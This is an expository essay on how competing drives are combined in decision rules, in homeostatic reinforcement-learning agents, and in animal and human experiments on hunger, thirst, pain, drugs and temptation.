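Suppose an animal is hungry and thirsty and can go to a place with food, a place with water, or a place with some of both. This is an easier version of the Buridan's ass puzzle, in which a donkey is stuck midway between food and water. A 2023 Stanford University study tried the original puzzle on mice. Let the three places score 6, 0 and 4 for hunger, and 0, 5 and 4 for thirst.

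| Rule | Food | Water | Mixed spot | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single score | 6 | 5 | 4 | Food |
| Sum of scores | 6 | 5 | 8 | Mixed spot |
| Sum, with hunger's scores multiplied by five | 30 | 5 | 24 | Food |
| Sum after rescaling each drive from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.47 | Mixed spot |
| The same, with hunger's scores multiplied by five | 1 | 1 | 1.47 | Mixed spot |

Humphrys's model creature follows the rule in the top row. Under that rule, the animal always goes to one drive's highest-scoring place, so it can't choose the mixed spot here, even though that spot suits both drives fairly well. It would choose food even if hunger's top score were only slightly above thirst's.

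When the animal adds the scores, hunger has to more than double before the animal chooses the option that better satisfies hunger over the mixed spot. Even then, thirst has some influence, because it would decide between two places with equal amounts of food, however hungry the animal was.

Rescaling sets each drive's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1, so multiplying all of hunger's scores by five changes nothing. It also prevents either drive from adding more than 1 to the gap between two places, so if thirst favors the water by the full 1, hunger can at most produce a tie. In this example, the rule limits hunger's influence more than hunger's strength does. Multiplying the two drives' scores together, as some ways of pooling probability distributions do, would also make their overall strength irrelevant, but a zero from either drive would then rule a place out.

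These limits would be dangerous for a real animal. An animal that is starving and only slightly thirsty should go to the food, but rescaling prevents this by giving both drives the same range. A drive that barely distinguishes the three places would also influence the choice as much as one on which the animal's life depends.

The pattern of scores still matters after rescaling. If hunger's score for the mixed spot fell from 4 to 1, the spot's total would drop to 0.97, and the animal would go to the food or the water instead. Even an option that the animal never takes can change its choice. If there is also some rotten meat, which hunger scores at −18 and thirst at 0, hunger's rescaled scores for food, water and the mixed spot become 1, 0.75 and 0.92, while thirst's stay at 0, 1 and 0.8. The totals are now 1 for the food, 1.75 for the water, 1.72 for the mixed spot and 0 for the meat, so the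 animal goes to the water instead of the mixed spot. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* warns more generally that many ways of combining subagents' preferences don't produce a consistent ordering.

The rule that a switch like the basal ganglia would follow depends on what its channels stand for. If hunger and thirst each had a channel, the stronger signal would win, and an animal that was more hungry than thirsty would go to the food. But if the channels stood for places instead, signals from hunger and thirst could add up before reaching the switch, and the same animal would go to the spot with both food and water. So we can't tell whether an animal can compromise between its drives just from knowing that its brain has a winner-take-all circuit.

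### Why the best achievable brain may contain conflict

Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, analysed decision-making structures mathematically. They found that when a brain faces natural physiological limits, the best possible structure can include "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even though the whole structure has a single purpose. They therefore argue that natural selection need not have removed competing drives, although a brain that simply worked out what was best for the animal would apparently have no use for them.

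An example shows how a limit on memory could have this effect. Suppose an animal can distinguish ten levels each of hunger, thirst and danger. A unified system that stores the best response to every combination needs 1,000 entries. If the brain has room for only 30, the unified system has to treat many situations alike, perhaps by distinguishing three levels of each, which takes 27 entries. Three specialists with ten entries each fit in the same space and keep all ten levels. Because each responds to only one need, they often favour different actions, but choosing among those actions may still serve the animal better than the cruder unified system. With room for all 1,000 entries, the unified system would do at least as well as the specialists, and the reason for having them would disappear.

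*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* makes a similar case for modules in models of human behaviour, because a single learner's work grows exponentially with the number of things it tracks.

Livnat and Pippenger attribute the benefit of a divided mind to limited computing power, whereas Bisin and Iantchev attribute it to the fact that a mutation in one module may do no harm. Livnat and Pippenger's result shows that conflict can be part of the best design, not that it always is. It also doesn't imply that a selfish agent will take over for good, since Minsky's argument that such a takeover would be fatal applies to these agents too.

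### How an agent learns what food is worth

A real animal has to learn the scores that the example with food and water took for granted. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a theory of this in 2011, called homeostatic reinforcement learning. The agent has internal variables, such as its temperature or its store of nutrients, and each has a set point, the level that is best for the body. A drive function measures how far all the variables are from their set points, and an action is rewarding to the extent that it reduces this distance. One such function, for an animal that needs only food and water, is

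D = √(f⁴ + w⁴),

where f and w are its shortages of food and water.

Suppose a meal reduces f from 3 to 2. If w is 1, D falls from 9.1 to 4.1, so the meal is worth about 4.9. If w is 4, D falls from 18.4 to 16.5, so the same meal is worth about 1.9. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) lists this effect among the theory's main properties and reports that experimenters have observed such competition between needs in behaviour. The effect depends on the shape of the drive function. If D were f + w, the meal would be worth 1 however thirsty the animal was.

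Thirst can limit hunger regardless of the selection rule. Severe thirst lowers the value of food to the animal before any bids compete, so hunger's bid may already be weak.

### Four learners in one body

Dulberg and colleagues compared an agent that learns from one combined drive with an agent that has a separate learner for each need. Both moved around a simulated grid with four resources, each most plentiful around a different point. Each agent could detect only its own four internal levels and the resources in the three-by-three block of squares around it. Each level began at 0.5, had a target of 5, and fell by 0.004 at every step unless the agent took in more of that resource. Each agent had a single run of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

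The unified agent had one neural network, which learned from the combined drive. The divided agent had four, each rewarded according to a single need. At every step, each of the four gave a value to every possible move, and the agent added up the values for each move and took the one with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so the divided agent had no advantage in size. Dulberg and colleagues also had the learners weight future rewards by the amount that worked best for the unified agent.

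Learning agents usually need to try random moves at first, or they may settle for the first resource they find. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this random phase from a single step to 10,000. The unified agent did better with a longer phase. The divided agent hardly needed one, and with a single step it did as well as the best unified agents or better. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that acting on one need also provides exploration for the others. When the thirst learner's values lead the agent to water, the hunger learner also learns how much food is there.

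Halfway through another run, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, a value that neither agent had encountered. The divided agent kept its other three levels close to their targets, while the unified agent could no longer keep its other three steady and showed no clear recovery.

The drive function may explain much of this difference. A level stuck at 20 is 15 away from its target. When every other need is satisfied, halving a deviation of 1 is worth 0.75 to the unified agent. With one level stuck 15 away, the same improvement is worth about 0.002. A single stuck need can therefore make improvements in the others nearly worthless without outcompeting any of them. In the divided agent, the learner for the stuck level gets no reward whatever the agent does, so its values for the different moves should eventually become equal and stop affecting the choice.

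The experiment therefore changed two things at once, the number of learners and the way their rewards combined. The divided agent's four rewards add up to the total reduction in squared deviations, whereas the unified agent's reward for reducing one deviation shrinks when any other is large. A unified agent that learned from the total would be a fairer comparison. If it also coped with the stuck level, much of the divided agent's robustness would come from the way its rewards combine.

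*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the fuller version of Dulberg and colleagues' work, reports simulations in various environments. The divided agents again explored without prompting and adapted better to change, and they coped well as the number of needs increased. Dulberg and colleagues attribute the agents' robustness partly to this exploration and partly to a more efficient way of representing the environment.

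A grid-world simulation can show that separate learners sometimes help, but not that animals have them. The 2022 experiment also left out most of what makes inner conflict difficult. Its resources never ran out, nothing in the grid was dangerous, and the agent couldn't die from neglecting a need. All four needs had the same target and fell at the same rate, so the learners' values were comparable from the start. A real animal would have to work out how much food is worth a given amount of water, which is what the dispute over a common currency is about.

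The agents were also very short-sighted. They discounted rewards by half for each further step, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth of an immediate one. A goal as distant as a dieter's target weight for next summer would have had no effect on such an agent's choices. Longer planning could also cause problems for the rule of adding values. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars showed in 2003 that separate learners can make the whole agent choose badly if each values a move as though it would control every later move. Hunger and thirst might both favour the same step because food lies beyond it in one direction and water in another, although the agent can go on to only one of them next.

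Dulberg and colleagues propose that another learner could adjust how much weight each need gets. This would let hunger count for more during a famine, but that learner would then have much of the control.

### Drives that act early, and set points that move

Even a simple drive can gain some foresight through learning. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulation in which a bell warns an animal that it is about to get cold. At first the animal lets its temperature fall. After training, it shivers when it hears the bell and warms up before the cold arrives. No part of the animal has to form an explicit plan, because the bell has become part of the situation in which shivering is rewarded. By the same process, a dieter's hunger could come to influence which street she takes well before she smells any pastry.

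Learning can also lead an agent to let one need get worse for a while. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever, which moves body temperature away from its usual level but helps the body fight an infection. Someone who measured only temperature would think its regulation had failed. Similarly, an animal that ignores its hunger for an hour may be on its way to a place where it can both eat and drink, so that hour is weak evidence that hunger has little control over its choices.

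Others have taken homeostatic learning beyond small simulated worlds. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to eating over long periods, and Yoshida and colleagues report that the method also works in physical robots. In 2025 researchers outlined a framework for artificial agents that are mortal and must regulate their own internal states, hoping that such agents would be robust and trustworthy.

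Most of these models assume fixed set points. Yoshida and colleagues also discuss a version with movable set points, which Keramati, Gutkin and Serge Ahmed used to model cocaine addiction. In the grid agents, each separate drive equals the square of the distance between the current level and the set point. If the level is 4 and the set point is 5, the drive is 1. If the set point rises to 7 while the level stays at 4, the drive is 9. A drug that raised its own set point could therefore strengthen the drive to take it without limit, unless the selection rule capped that drive's influence.

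## Animal experiments that set one need against another

Dulberg and colleagues gave their grid agents four needs that were equally urgent from the start. Experimenters can't arrange that in a living animal, but they can make an animal hungry, make it thirsty or frightened as well, and see what it does. They can also stimulate the nerve cells that normally respond to a need, without creating the need.

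### Hunger against thirst, fear and company

Much recent work on hunger relies on AgRP neurons, a small class of cells in the hypothalamus named after agouti-related peptide, which they produce. They are fairly quiet in a well-fed mouse and become active when it goes without food. Experimenters can make these cells sensitive to light or to a drug, then activate them to produce something like hunger in a mouse that has just eaten.

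Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger-driven motivational state competition*, used AgRP neurons to test how hunger ranks against other drives. In behavioural tests, hunger suppressed thirst, anxiety, inborn fear and interest in other mice, but often only when the mouse could get at food. This fits the bidding models better than the idea that hunger simply dulls every other motive. In the bidding models, hunger raises the bid for eating, which matters most when eating is possible. If hunger dulled every other motive, a hungry mouse would be bolder and less sociable even when no food was available.

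In The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?*, the biologist Nicholas Betley describes unpublished work with mice that could smell a predator. The mice put food first only when his team activated a large number of their hunger neurons; otherwise fear determined the choice. The number needed differed from mouse to mouse. The result shows a limit on fear more than on hunger, because a smell is a fairly mild threat. Another study found that mice will approach a live rat to get food. Betley suspects that hunger would not override an immediate attack, but this is still a guess. Activating the neurons as strongly as possible may also produce a stronger signal than any natural fast.

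Researchers disagree somewhat about how hunger overrides fear. Betley's team has not found a brain region where the two interact directly, but Henning Fenselau's team identified one where AgRP activity strengthens hunger signals and weakens anxiety signals. The study, *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation*, attributes the effect to neuropeptide Y, a chemical messenger that AgRP neurons release.

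Hunger may also make the alternatives less attractive. The preprint *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgRP neurons amplify the brain's dopamine response to food and reduce its response to other rewards. They act indirectly, by lifting some of the inhibition on dopamine neurons, so that these respond more when the mouse comes across food. If this is right, when a hungry mouse ignores another mouse, hunger may already have weakened its wish for company. An observer who assumed that the wish was at full strength would overestimate hunger's power to override it.

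### Hunger against pain

Whether hunger overrides pain depends on the kind of pain. In *A Neural Circuit for the Suppression of Pain*, Alhadeff, Su and colleagues (2018) injected mice in the paw with a chemical that caused inflammation. Hungry mice spent less time licking the inflamed paw than other mice did. But hunger did not change how mice reacted to brief pain from heat or pressure. Brief pain also reduced appetite and the activity of neurons that drive hunger.

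Betley, who led this work, told The Transmitter that an animal with an injury that takes months to heal can't just stay in its nest, because it has to go out and eat. But a burn needs an immediate response, and an animal that ignored it to keep eating could be badly hurt.

About 300 AgRP neurons seem to be responsible for the effect on lasting pain. They connect to the parabrachial nucleus, a relay for pain signals near the base of the brain. Activating them blocked the response to the inflamed paw as effectively as painkillers did. Hunger seems to have weakened the pain before the two could compete, much as severe thirst lowers the value of a meal in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. The paw test didn't offer a choice between two rewards, such as food and water.

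Other urgent needs affect lasting pain in the same way as hunger. *A parabrachial hub for need-state control of enduring pain*, published in 2025, identifies neurons in the parabrachial relay that become more active during chronic pain and whose activity predicts how mice cope with it. Hunger, thirst and signs of a predator all reduced that activity.

Pain also reaches the feeding system by more than one path. Activating one pathway made mice eat less often and earn fewer food rewards as the work required for each one rose. This pathway is separate from another that signals danger, according to *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*. It is therefore hard to say how strongly pain competes with hunger, since the same mouse on the same day could keep eating despite an ache but stop because of a burn.

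### Hungry and thirsty at once

An experiment that switches on hunger alone is bound to favour hunger. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) deprived mice of both food and water and let them choose. Each mouse had two spouts within equal reach, one for liquid food and one for water. One odour meant that both were available, and the mouse got whichever it licked towards first. Another odour meant that neither was available. Fifteen mice took part in 22 sessions and made hundreds of choices in each, until they had had enough food and water.

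A mouse would take food many times in a row, switch suddenly to water, stay with water for a while and then switch back. Its earlier pattern of eating and drinking didn't predict how long the next run would last. The mice didn't satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, and they didn't choose at random. They also didn't always serve whichever need was greater, which would have led them to alternate regularly once the two were level.

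When the two needs were about equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time. Even when the other need was greater, it generally did so more than 80% of the time. The lengths of the runs fit a process in which every choice has the same 6.1% chance of being a switch, so an average run lasts about 16 choices. At that rate, ten choices in a row would all be the same about 57% of the time. Someone who saw the mouse choose food all ten times might well conclude that hunger dominated thirst, although the mouse would drink again before the session ended.

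Over a whole session, a mouse was still more likely to choose water the thirstier it was relative to its hunger. Some of this link is true by definition, because Richman and colleagues measured need by how much the mouse went on to eat and drink before it was full, so a mouse that went on to drink a lot counted as thirsty.

They avoided this problem by stimulating neurons that produce thirst. They did this 69 times, for ten seconds each time, in two mice that were hungry but not thirsty. Sometimes the stimulation made the mouse switch from food to water, and sometimes the same stimulation had no visible effect and the mouse carried on eating. When mice did switch, they often kept choosing water for ten seconds or more after the stimulation ended.

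Richman and colleagues explain this with a model in which the brain's state moves like a ball on an uneven surface. One dip in the surface stands for seeking food and another for seeking water. Hunger deepens the first dip and thirst the second, and each dip gets shallower as the mouse satisfies that need. At every moment,

movement = a × (pull of the slope) + b × (random push),

where a and b set how much the slope and the random pushes count. If b is too large, the ball hops back and forth constantly. If it is too small, the ball gets stuck, and the animal goes on eating however thirsty it becomes.

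The model implies that a mouse is more likely to switch the longer it waits between choices, even if neither need has changed. The mice did show this, though with a good deal of scatter. Recordings from seven mice also support the model. About a fifth of the neurons carried information about the next choice during the second before the odour arrived, when the mouse couldn't have known a choice was coming. This activity usually predicted the next choice well, but it did so poorly just before a switch, when the ball should be near the ridge between the two dips.

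In this account, a need affects how likely the animal is to start seeking food or water and how long it continues, and it has nearly complete control until the animal stops. This temporary capture happened even though switching took the mice almost no effort. Most of them were held still and could switch by licking to the other side, so they had no walk between food and water that would make long runs of eating or drinking sensible.

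### A cue for salt

A drive can also have little visible effect for most of an animal's life and then take control at once. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a metal lever slid into the cage, a tube was about to squirt intensely salty water into their mouths. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to stay away from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that drained sodium from their bodies, a condition that laboratory rats almost never experience. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, although they had not tasted salt since losing the sodium.

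The rats could not have known from past experience that the salt was now worth having. A controller that stores the average of past results would still have given the lever a negative value. Multiplying that value by the strength of the need would only make it more negative. If the lever is worth −8 and a need for salt triples the value of everything salty, the lever is worth −24, and the rats should have moved away faster. The need has to turn a negative value into a positive one. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, the body's current state therefore helps determine a cue's value whenever the cue appears.

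Similar reversals occur when rats taste the salt itself. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that salty water normally made rats lick less and lowered the activity of their dopamine neurons below its resting level. After sodium depletion, the rats licked vigorously, and the neurons responded even more strongly than they had to sugar. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* notes that rats also respond more for salt the first time they are depleted, before they can have learned its effects.

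Berridge explains why the rats approached the lever by distinguishing "wanting" from "liking". "Liking" is the pleasure of getting something. Researchers judge it in rats from facial reactions, such as licking the lips after sugar and gaping after something bitter. "Wanting" is the pull of a reward, or of a cue for it, and shows in how eagerly the animal approaches or works. The quotation marks indicate that neither has to be conscious. The rats at the lever "wanted" a taste they had only ever disliked.

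*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes how hunger usually makes food more pleasant to an animal and cues for food more attractive. But experimenters can separate the pleasure from the attraction. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine still show normal signs of pleasure at sugar, yet they starve unless someone feeds them. In 2000 Cindy Wyvell and Kent Berridge instead raised dopamine by injecting amphetamine into part of the brain's reward system. A cue for sugar then made rats press a lever for it much more than usual, but the sugar produced no more signs of pleasure.

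"Wanting" can rise while pleasure stays the same, so pleasure doesn't limit how much control an appetite can have, as it would if animals pursued things only as far as they enjoyed them. But wanting does depend on the cue and on the state of the body. The salt lever's pull appeared within a day of the rats losing sodium, and it should fade just as readily once they have enough.

### Pigeons that peck away their food

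An animal can even lose food because it is drawn to the cue that signals the food. In experiments by Brown and Jenkins, a key lit up shortly before a feeder delivered grain. The pigeons didn't have to do anything to get the grain, but 68 of the 70 birds pecked the lit key at some point in 160 trials, according to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*.

In 1969 David and Harriet Williams ran trials in which a key lit up and grain followed, unless the pigeon pecked the key. The birds kept pecking, even though a peck meant no food on that trial. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* reports that only one of them collected more than 90% of the available food in the first experiment. It also describes a computer model that combines a hardwired Pavlovian controller with a system that learns the consequences of actions. In the model, birds like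 the others lose almost half of 50 possible rewards in a session and don't improve with practice.

Both sides of this conflict come from hunger. A hungry pigeon pecks at the key, but it also needs the food that a peck cancels. The pecking can't take over completely for long. If a bird pecked on every trial, food would never follow the light, and the light would stop being a signal for food. The pecking should then die down, which would bring the food back and start the process again. Because the procedure itself limits the loss, a bird that still gets half its food hasn't necessarily shown any restraint.

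Later work suggests that the pecking is less rigid than it seemed. Federico Sanabria and colleagues argued in 2006 that cancelling the food does reduce it. Birds that couldn't stop pecking moved to a second lit key when pecking it didn't cancel the food. The impulse still made them peck, but losing food could change what they pecked, much as Miller's blocked appetites moved to a safer substitute.

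### Stimulating the brain directly

In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press one lever for food and another for a pulse of electricity to the brain. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour pressing the second lever that they ate too little and began to starve. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, where stimulation is also rewarding, ate enough.

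Few animal experiments come closer to showing dominance by one subsystem than this one, in which rats gave up food they needed to survive in order to get brain stimulation. This may be partly because stimulation doesn't satisfy any need. Each pellet leaves a rat slightly less hungry, so the next is worth less to it, but one pulse of stimulation doesn't seem to make the next less rewarding.

The short session also made a difference. In 1964 Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer reported that rats with access to stimulation day and night pressed for it at a high rate for weeks and still ate and drank enough to stay healthy. Suppose a rat stops for a meal every three hours, or eight times a day. If it has both levers for only one hour a day, at a random point in its cycle, it will start a meal in only one session out of three. Anyone who saw only those sessions would think it had almost no interest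 in food. But the length of the session can't be the whole explanation, because a hungrier rat should stop for food sooner, and the hypothalamic rats didn't stop soon enough.

In a 2018 study, Vincent Pascoli and colleagues tested a similar reward against pain. They let mice press a lever that activated their dopamine neurons with light, then added electric shocks. Some mice stopped pressing and others kept going. The two groups differed in the strength of a connection from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in judging what things are worth, to the dorsal striatum, part of the basal ganglia. When the experimenters strengthened this connection in mice that had stopped, the mice resumed pressing despite the shocks. Weakening it in the mice that had kept pressing had the opposite effect.

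The reward's control over a mouse therefore depended on more than how strongly the reward activated dopamine neurons. Carrying on despite a shock doesn't prove dominance either, because a stronger shock might have stopped more of the mice.

### Cocaine or sweet water

Cocaine raises dopamine levels too, and rats take a lot of it when they have nothing else to press for. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between a lever that delivered cocaine into a vein and one that gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Every day the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. They had free access to food and water in their home cages, so hunger and thirst gave them little reason to choose the sweet water.

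When rats could choose between saccharin and cocaine, 94% preferred saccharin. They had no trouble learning what the cocaine lever did, and they preferred cocaine when the alternative was plain water or nothing. Lenoir and colleagues then tried several ways to reverse the preference for saccharin.

| Change to the experiment | Rats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the cocaine dose from 0.25 to 1.5 mg | 11 | No change in preference |
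| Delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds | 11 | Slightly fewer choices of saccharin, but still a preference for it |
| Raising the price of both rewards from 2 presses to 8 | 10 | Stronger preference for saccharin |
| Starting with rats that already preferred the cocaine lever | 24 | All but two gave up that preference |
| Giving six hours of cocaine a day for 18 days beforehand | 11 | None preferred cocaine |
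| Giving an hour of cocaine just before the choices | 10 | Preference for saccharin |

The test with larger doses bears most directly on the limits of a single drive. The largest dose was half of what causes convulsions and made the rats run around much more than the smallest did, but it had no effect on what they chose. Lenoir and colleagues concluded that cocaine's value to a rat is bounded. This fits poorly with theories that explain addiction by the amount of dopamine a drug releases, because in the studies they reviewed, cocaine raised dopamine in the reward system far more than sweet drinks did.

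With sweet water available, the rats still chose cocaine about 16% of the time, which came to roughly three doses a day including the compulsory samples. Rats with no alternative would take about 30 in the same period.

The experimenters also spaced the choices so that the effects of one dose had mostly worn off before the next choice. In most of the results, then, the rats were no longer intoxicated when they chose, and a rat that can take another dose while the last one is at its peak might choose differently. The test with an hour of cocaine beforehand partly addresses this problem, but even those rats had ten minutes between choices.

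### Drugs or company

Company, like sweet water, can compete with a drug. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Venniro, Zhang and colleagues let rats press a lever either for a drug or for time with another rat. The rats gave up both heroin and methamphetamine in favour of company, according to the US National Institute on Drug Abuse's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019). This was true of males and females, at different doses and after different periods of abstinence, and of rats with high scores on a scale modelled on the psychiatric criteria for addiction.

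The preference weakened when the experimenters delayed the company or punished the rats for choosing it. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes a later study with cocaine in which every rat chose company every time, except when it came after a long delay or with a punishment. These exceptions suggest how strong the preference is. As in Ainslie's formula, a rat could choose a drug simply because it comes first.

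Methamphetamine craving in rats usually grows over the first weeks without the drug. Venniro and colleagues report that it didn't grow in rats that had abstained because they chose company. Company may therefore prevent the drive for the drug from getting stronger, as well as outweigh it in a particular choice.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in male rats in *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, providing company before the test instead of as an alternative to the drug. They trained the rats to poke their noses into a hole for cocaine or heroin, stopped the supply until the poking declined, and left the rats in their cages for four weeks. They then turned on the light and tone that used to accompany the drug. Rats that had just spent half an hour with two young rats poked less than rats that had spent it alone. Toy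 rats and anaesthetised rats had no such effect, so the novelty of finding something in the box doesn't explain the difference.

Zheng and colleagues think that separate groups of dopamine neurons respond to company and to drug seeking, and that each group suppresses the other. Of 380 neurons they followed through both situations, 22% responded only to cocaine seeking, 17% only to contact with other rats, and 9% to both. The small overlap is weak support for their view, because chance alone would produce an overlap of about 8% if the two responses were unrelated. Better evidence is that neurons that responded strongly to one situation tended to respond weakly to the other. The experimenters also reduced drug seeking without giving the rats company, by activating a pathway that mainly reaches the neurons for social reward.

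### How the test affects the result

Experiments on monkeys seem to contradict those on rats. In older experiments that Lenoir and colleagues discuss, most monkeys chose high doses of cocaine over food, however much food was available, and some continued to do so despite severe weight loss. But the food was usually dry and barely sweet, and in the studies that used lightly sweetened pellets, a pellet took ten times as much work as a dose of cocaine. Even when one experiment offered sugar pellets on equal terms with cocaine, though, all the monkeys still preferred the highest dose of the drug. Monkeys may be more susceptible to cocaine than rats are, or a single gram of dry sugar may be too weak a reward to compete with it.

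*Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* concludes, however, that the vast majority of animals turn away from drugs when experimenters give them a broader choice. It also points out that most experiments let an animal choose only between taking a drug and doing nothing. Such a test can show that a drug is rewarding, but not that the animal would choose it over another reward.

A choice between two rewards shows only which one an animal prefers when each takes a given amount of work. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* kept cocaine at two lever presses and raised the number for sweet water in steps, to as many as 32, to find the point at which each of 11 rats chose the two equally often. If a rat reaches that point when sweet water takes 16 presses, it values a portion of sweet water at about eight doses of cocaine. This puts both rewards on a single scale, at least for that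 rat and those amounts. It also means that the preference for sweet water has a limit, because the rat chooses cocaine when sweet water takes more presses than that.

A different test can reverse the ranking of sugar and drugs. *Sugar addiction*, a review, concludes that rodents are less motivated to work for sugar than for cocaine or heroin, based mainly on experiments that offer one reward at a time. A rat may choose sweet water over a drug when both are available, yet give up working for sweet water sooner than for the drug when only one is offered. Cocaine also makes rats more active, so they could press the lever more often without valuing the drug more.

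An animal's life outside the test also affects how much of a drug it takes. *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* reports that isolation, disrupted parental care and defeat by other animals generally lead to greater use of amphetamine, cocaine, alcohol and heroin later. A drug may therefore have more control over one rat than over another with the same lever and dose, because of what happened to them before the experiment.

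Results from the same rats can support opposite conclusions. In the group of 11 that had cocaine for six hours a day, daily intake rose from about 7 mg to 26 mg in less than three weeks, which alone would suggest that the drug was coming to control their behavior. But after ten days of choosing between cocaine and sweet water, none of them preferred cocaine.

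## Laboratory and diary studies of temptation in people

A rat that doesn't press the cocaine lever may have resisted the drug or may not have wanted it, but people can report which. To find out how often people give in to desire in everyday life, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, gave 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, a device that beeped seven times a day for a week. At each beep, participants reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour. They rated how strong it was and how much it conflicted with their other goals, and said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

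### How often desire wins

The participants answered 92% of the beeps and described 7,827 desires, most often for food (28%), sleep (10%) or drink (9%). They said 47% of these desires conflicted at least somewhat with another goal, and they tried to resist 42% of them. They acted on 17% of the desires they tried to resist and 70% of those they didn't.

Together, these figures mean that people acted on about 7 of every 100 desires despite trying to resist, and on about 41 without trying to resist. So roughly 85% of the desires that people acted on met no resistance. Most cases of acting on an appetite in daily life are therefore weak evidence of its power, as were the dieter's pastries in a month when her plan allowed one treat before noon.

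Participants rated the strength of each desire from 0 to 7, with 7 labelled "irresistible", and gave 6% of their desires a 7. Hofmann and colleagues estimate that people who tried to resist an "irresistible" desire acted on it 26% of the time, compared with 11% for a desire of strength 1. When they didn't try, they acted on 71% of the "irresistible" ones. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that truly irresistible motives are quite uncommon. But someone who badly wants a coffee may choose 7 without meaning "irresistible" literally, so the result may reflect how people use the scale as much as how strong desires can get.

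Self-control varied with circumstances. When participants had drunk heavily, resisting a desire only reduced their chance of acting on it from 66% to 55%, though this estimate rests on few occasions because participants were sober about 92% of the time. Participants acted on 18% of resisted desires when they were with other people and 26% when they were alone. However, they were less likely to resist a desire if the people around them were already acting on it (28% of the time rather than 38%).

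Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) used the diaries to compare kinds of desire. Desires for sleep and leisure were the most troublesome, according to the University of Chicago's *Study finds lure of entertainment, work hard for people to resist*. This is partly because jobs leave so little time for either.

Self-reports could make resistance look more effective than it is, because someone who gives in may say afterwards that she never tried to resist. Participants also chose which desires to resist and may have chosen the ones they expected to overcome, so the gap between 70% and 17% doesn't measure how well resistance would have worked against the others. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have given in after answering the beep. If people later gave in to one in ten of the desires they had reported resisting successfully, the rate for resisted desires would rise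 from 17% to about 25%.

### Is there a separate impatient system?

The diaries don't show whether a desire and the effort to resist it come from different systems in the brain, but brain scans reported by Samuel McClure and colleagues in 2004 seemed to show that they do. Fourteen people chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one at least two weeks later. Several regions with strong links to dopamine neurons were more active when one of the sums was available that day. Other regions, towards the sides and back of the brain, were active whatever the delays. When people could have had money that day but chose to wait for the larger sum, these other regions were more active than the dopamine-linked ones. McClure's team concluded that an impatient system competes with a patient one.

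Money is an odd test of impatience because people can't consume it during a brain scan. For *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards*, McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007) therefore gave thirsty people small amounts of juice or water, with delays of minutes instead of weeks. The reward regions were again more active when a drink was available immediately.

Glimcher, Kable and Louie (2007), in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, point out that a single system could produce the same pattern. Suppose a woman values money according to the hyperbolic formula, with k at 0.02 per day. Twenty dollars is worth $20 to her if she gets it today and $12.50 if she gets it in thirty days. A brain region that tracked how much each reward was worth to her would be more active when she could have the money today, even if it also tracked the value of rewards months away.

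The two explanations differ in how fast activity should fall as the delay grows. By the formula, $50 in fifty days is worth $25 to this woman. A region's response to that offer should match the $25 her choices imply if there is one system, but only about $8 if the region belongs to an impatient system with a k of 0.1.

To test McClure's team's proposal of an impatient system in the brain, Glimcher and colleagues had ten people choose between $20 immediately and larger sums after delays of six hours to six months. The experimenters paid out some of the choices on debit cards, on the dates the participants had picked. From the choices alone, they worked out how quickly money lost value for each person as the delay grew, and this rate differed more than tenfold between the most and least patient participants. In each person, activity in three regions that McClure's team had assigned to the impatient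 system fell with delay at about the rate that person's choices implied. The researchers found no region where it fell faster or more slowly than that.

This is strong evidence against a separate impatient system in those regions. McClure's team had tried to allow for differences in value, but they assumed that everyone had the same constant weekly discount rate, which would understate the extra appeal of immediate money to anyone who discounts hyperbolically. Later work also fits a single system. *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity* reports that part of the supposedly impatient system was more active when adolescents chose the larger, later sum, although an impatient system should have been less active during those choices.

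Luo, Ainslie and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral and Neural Evidence of Incentive Bias for Immediate Rewards*, identified immediate and delayed rewards that people valued equally when choosing between them. When people weren't choosing, the immediate reward still attracted them more strongly, as measured by their behaviour and brain activity. So choosing may make people more patient than their immediate motivation would, as Ainslie's theory of personal rules implies. The result doesn't require two systems, but it does mean that a person's choices aren't the only measure of how strongly something attracts her.

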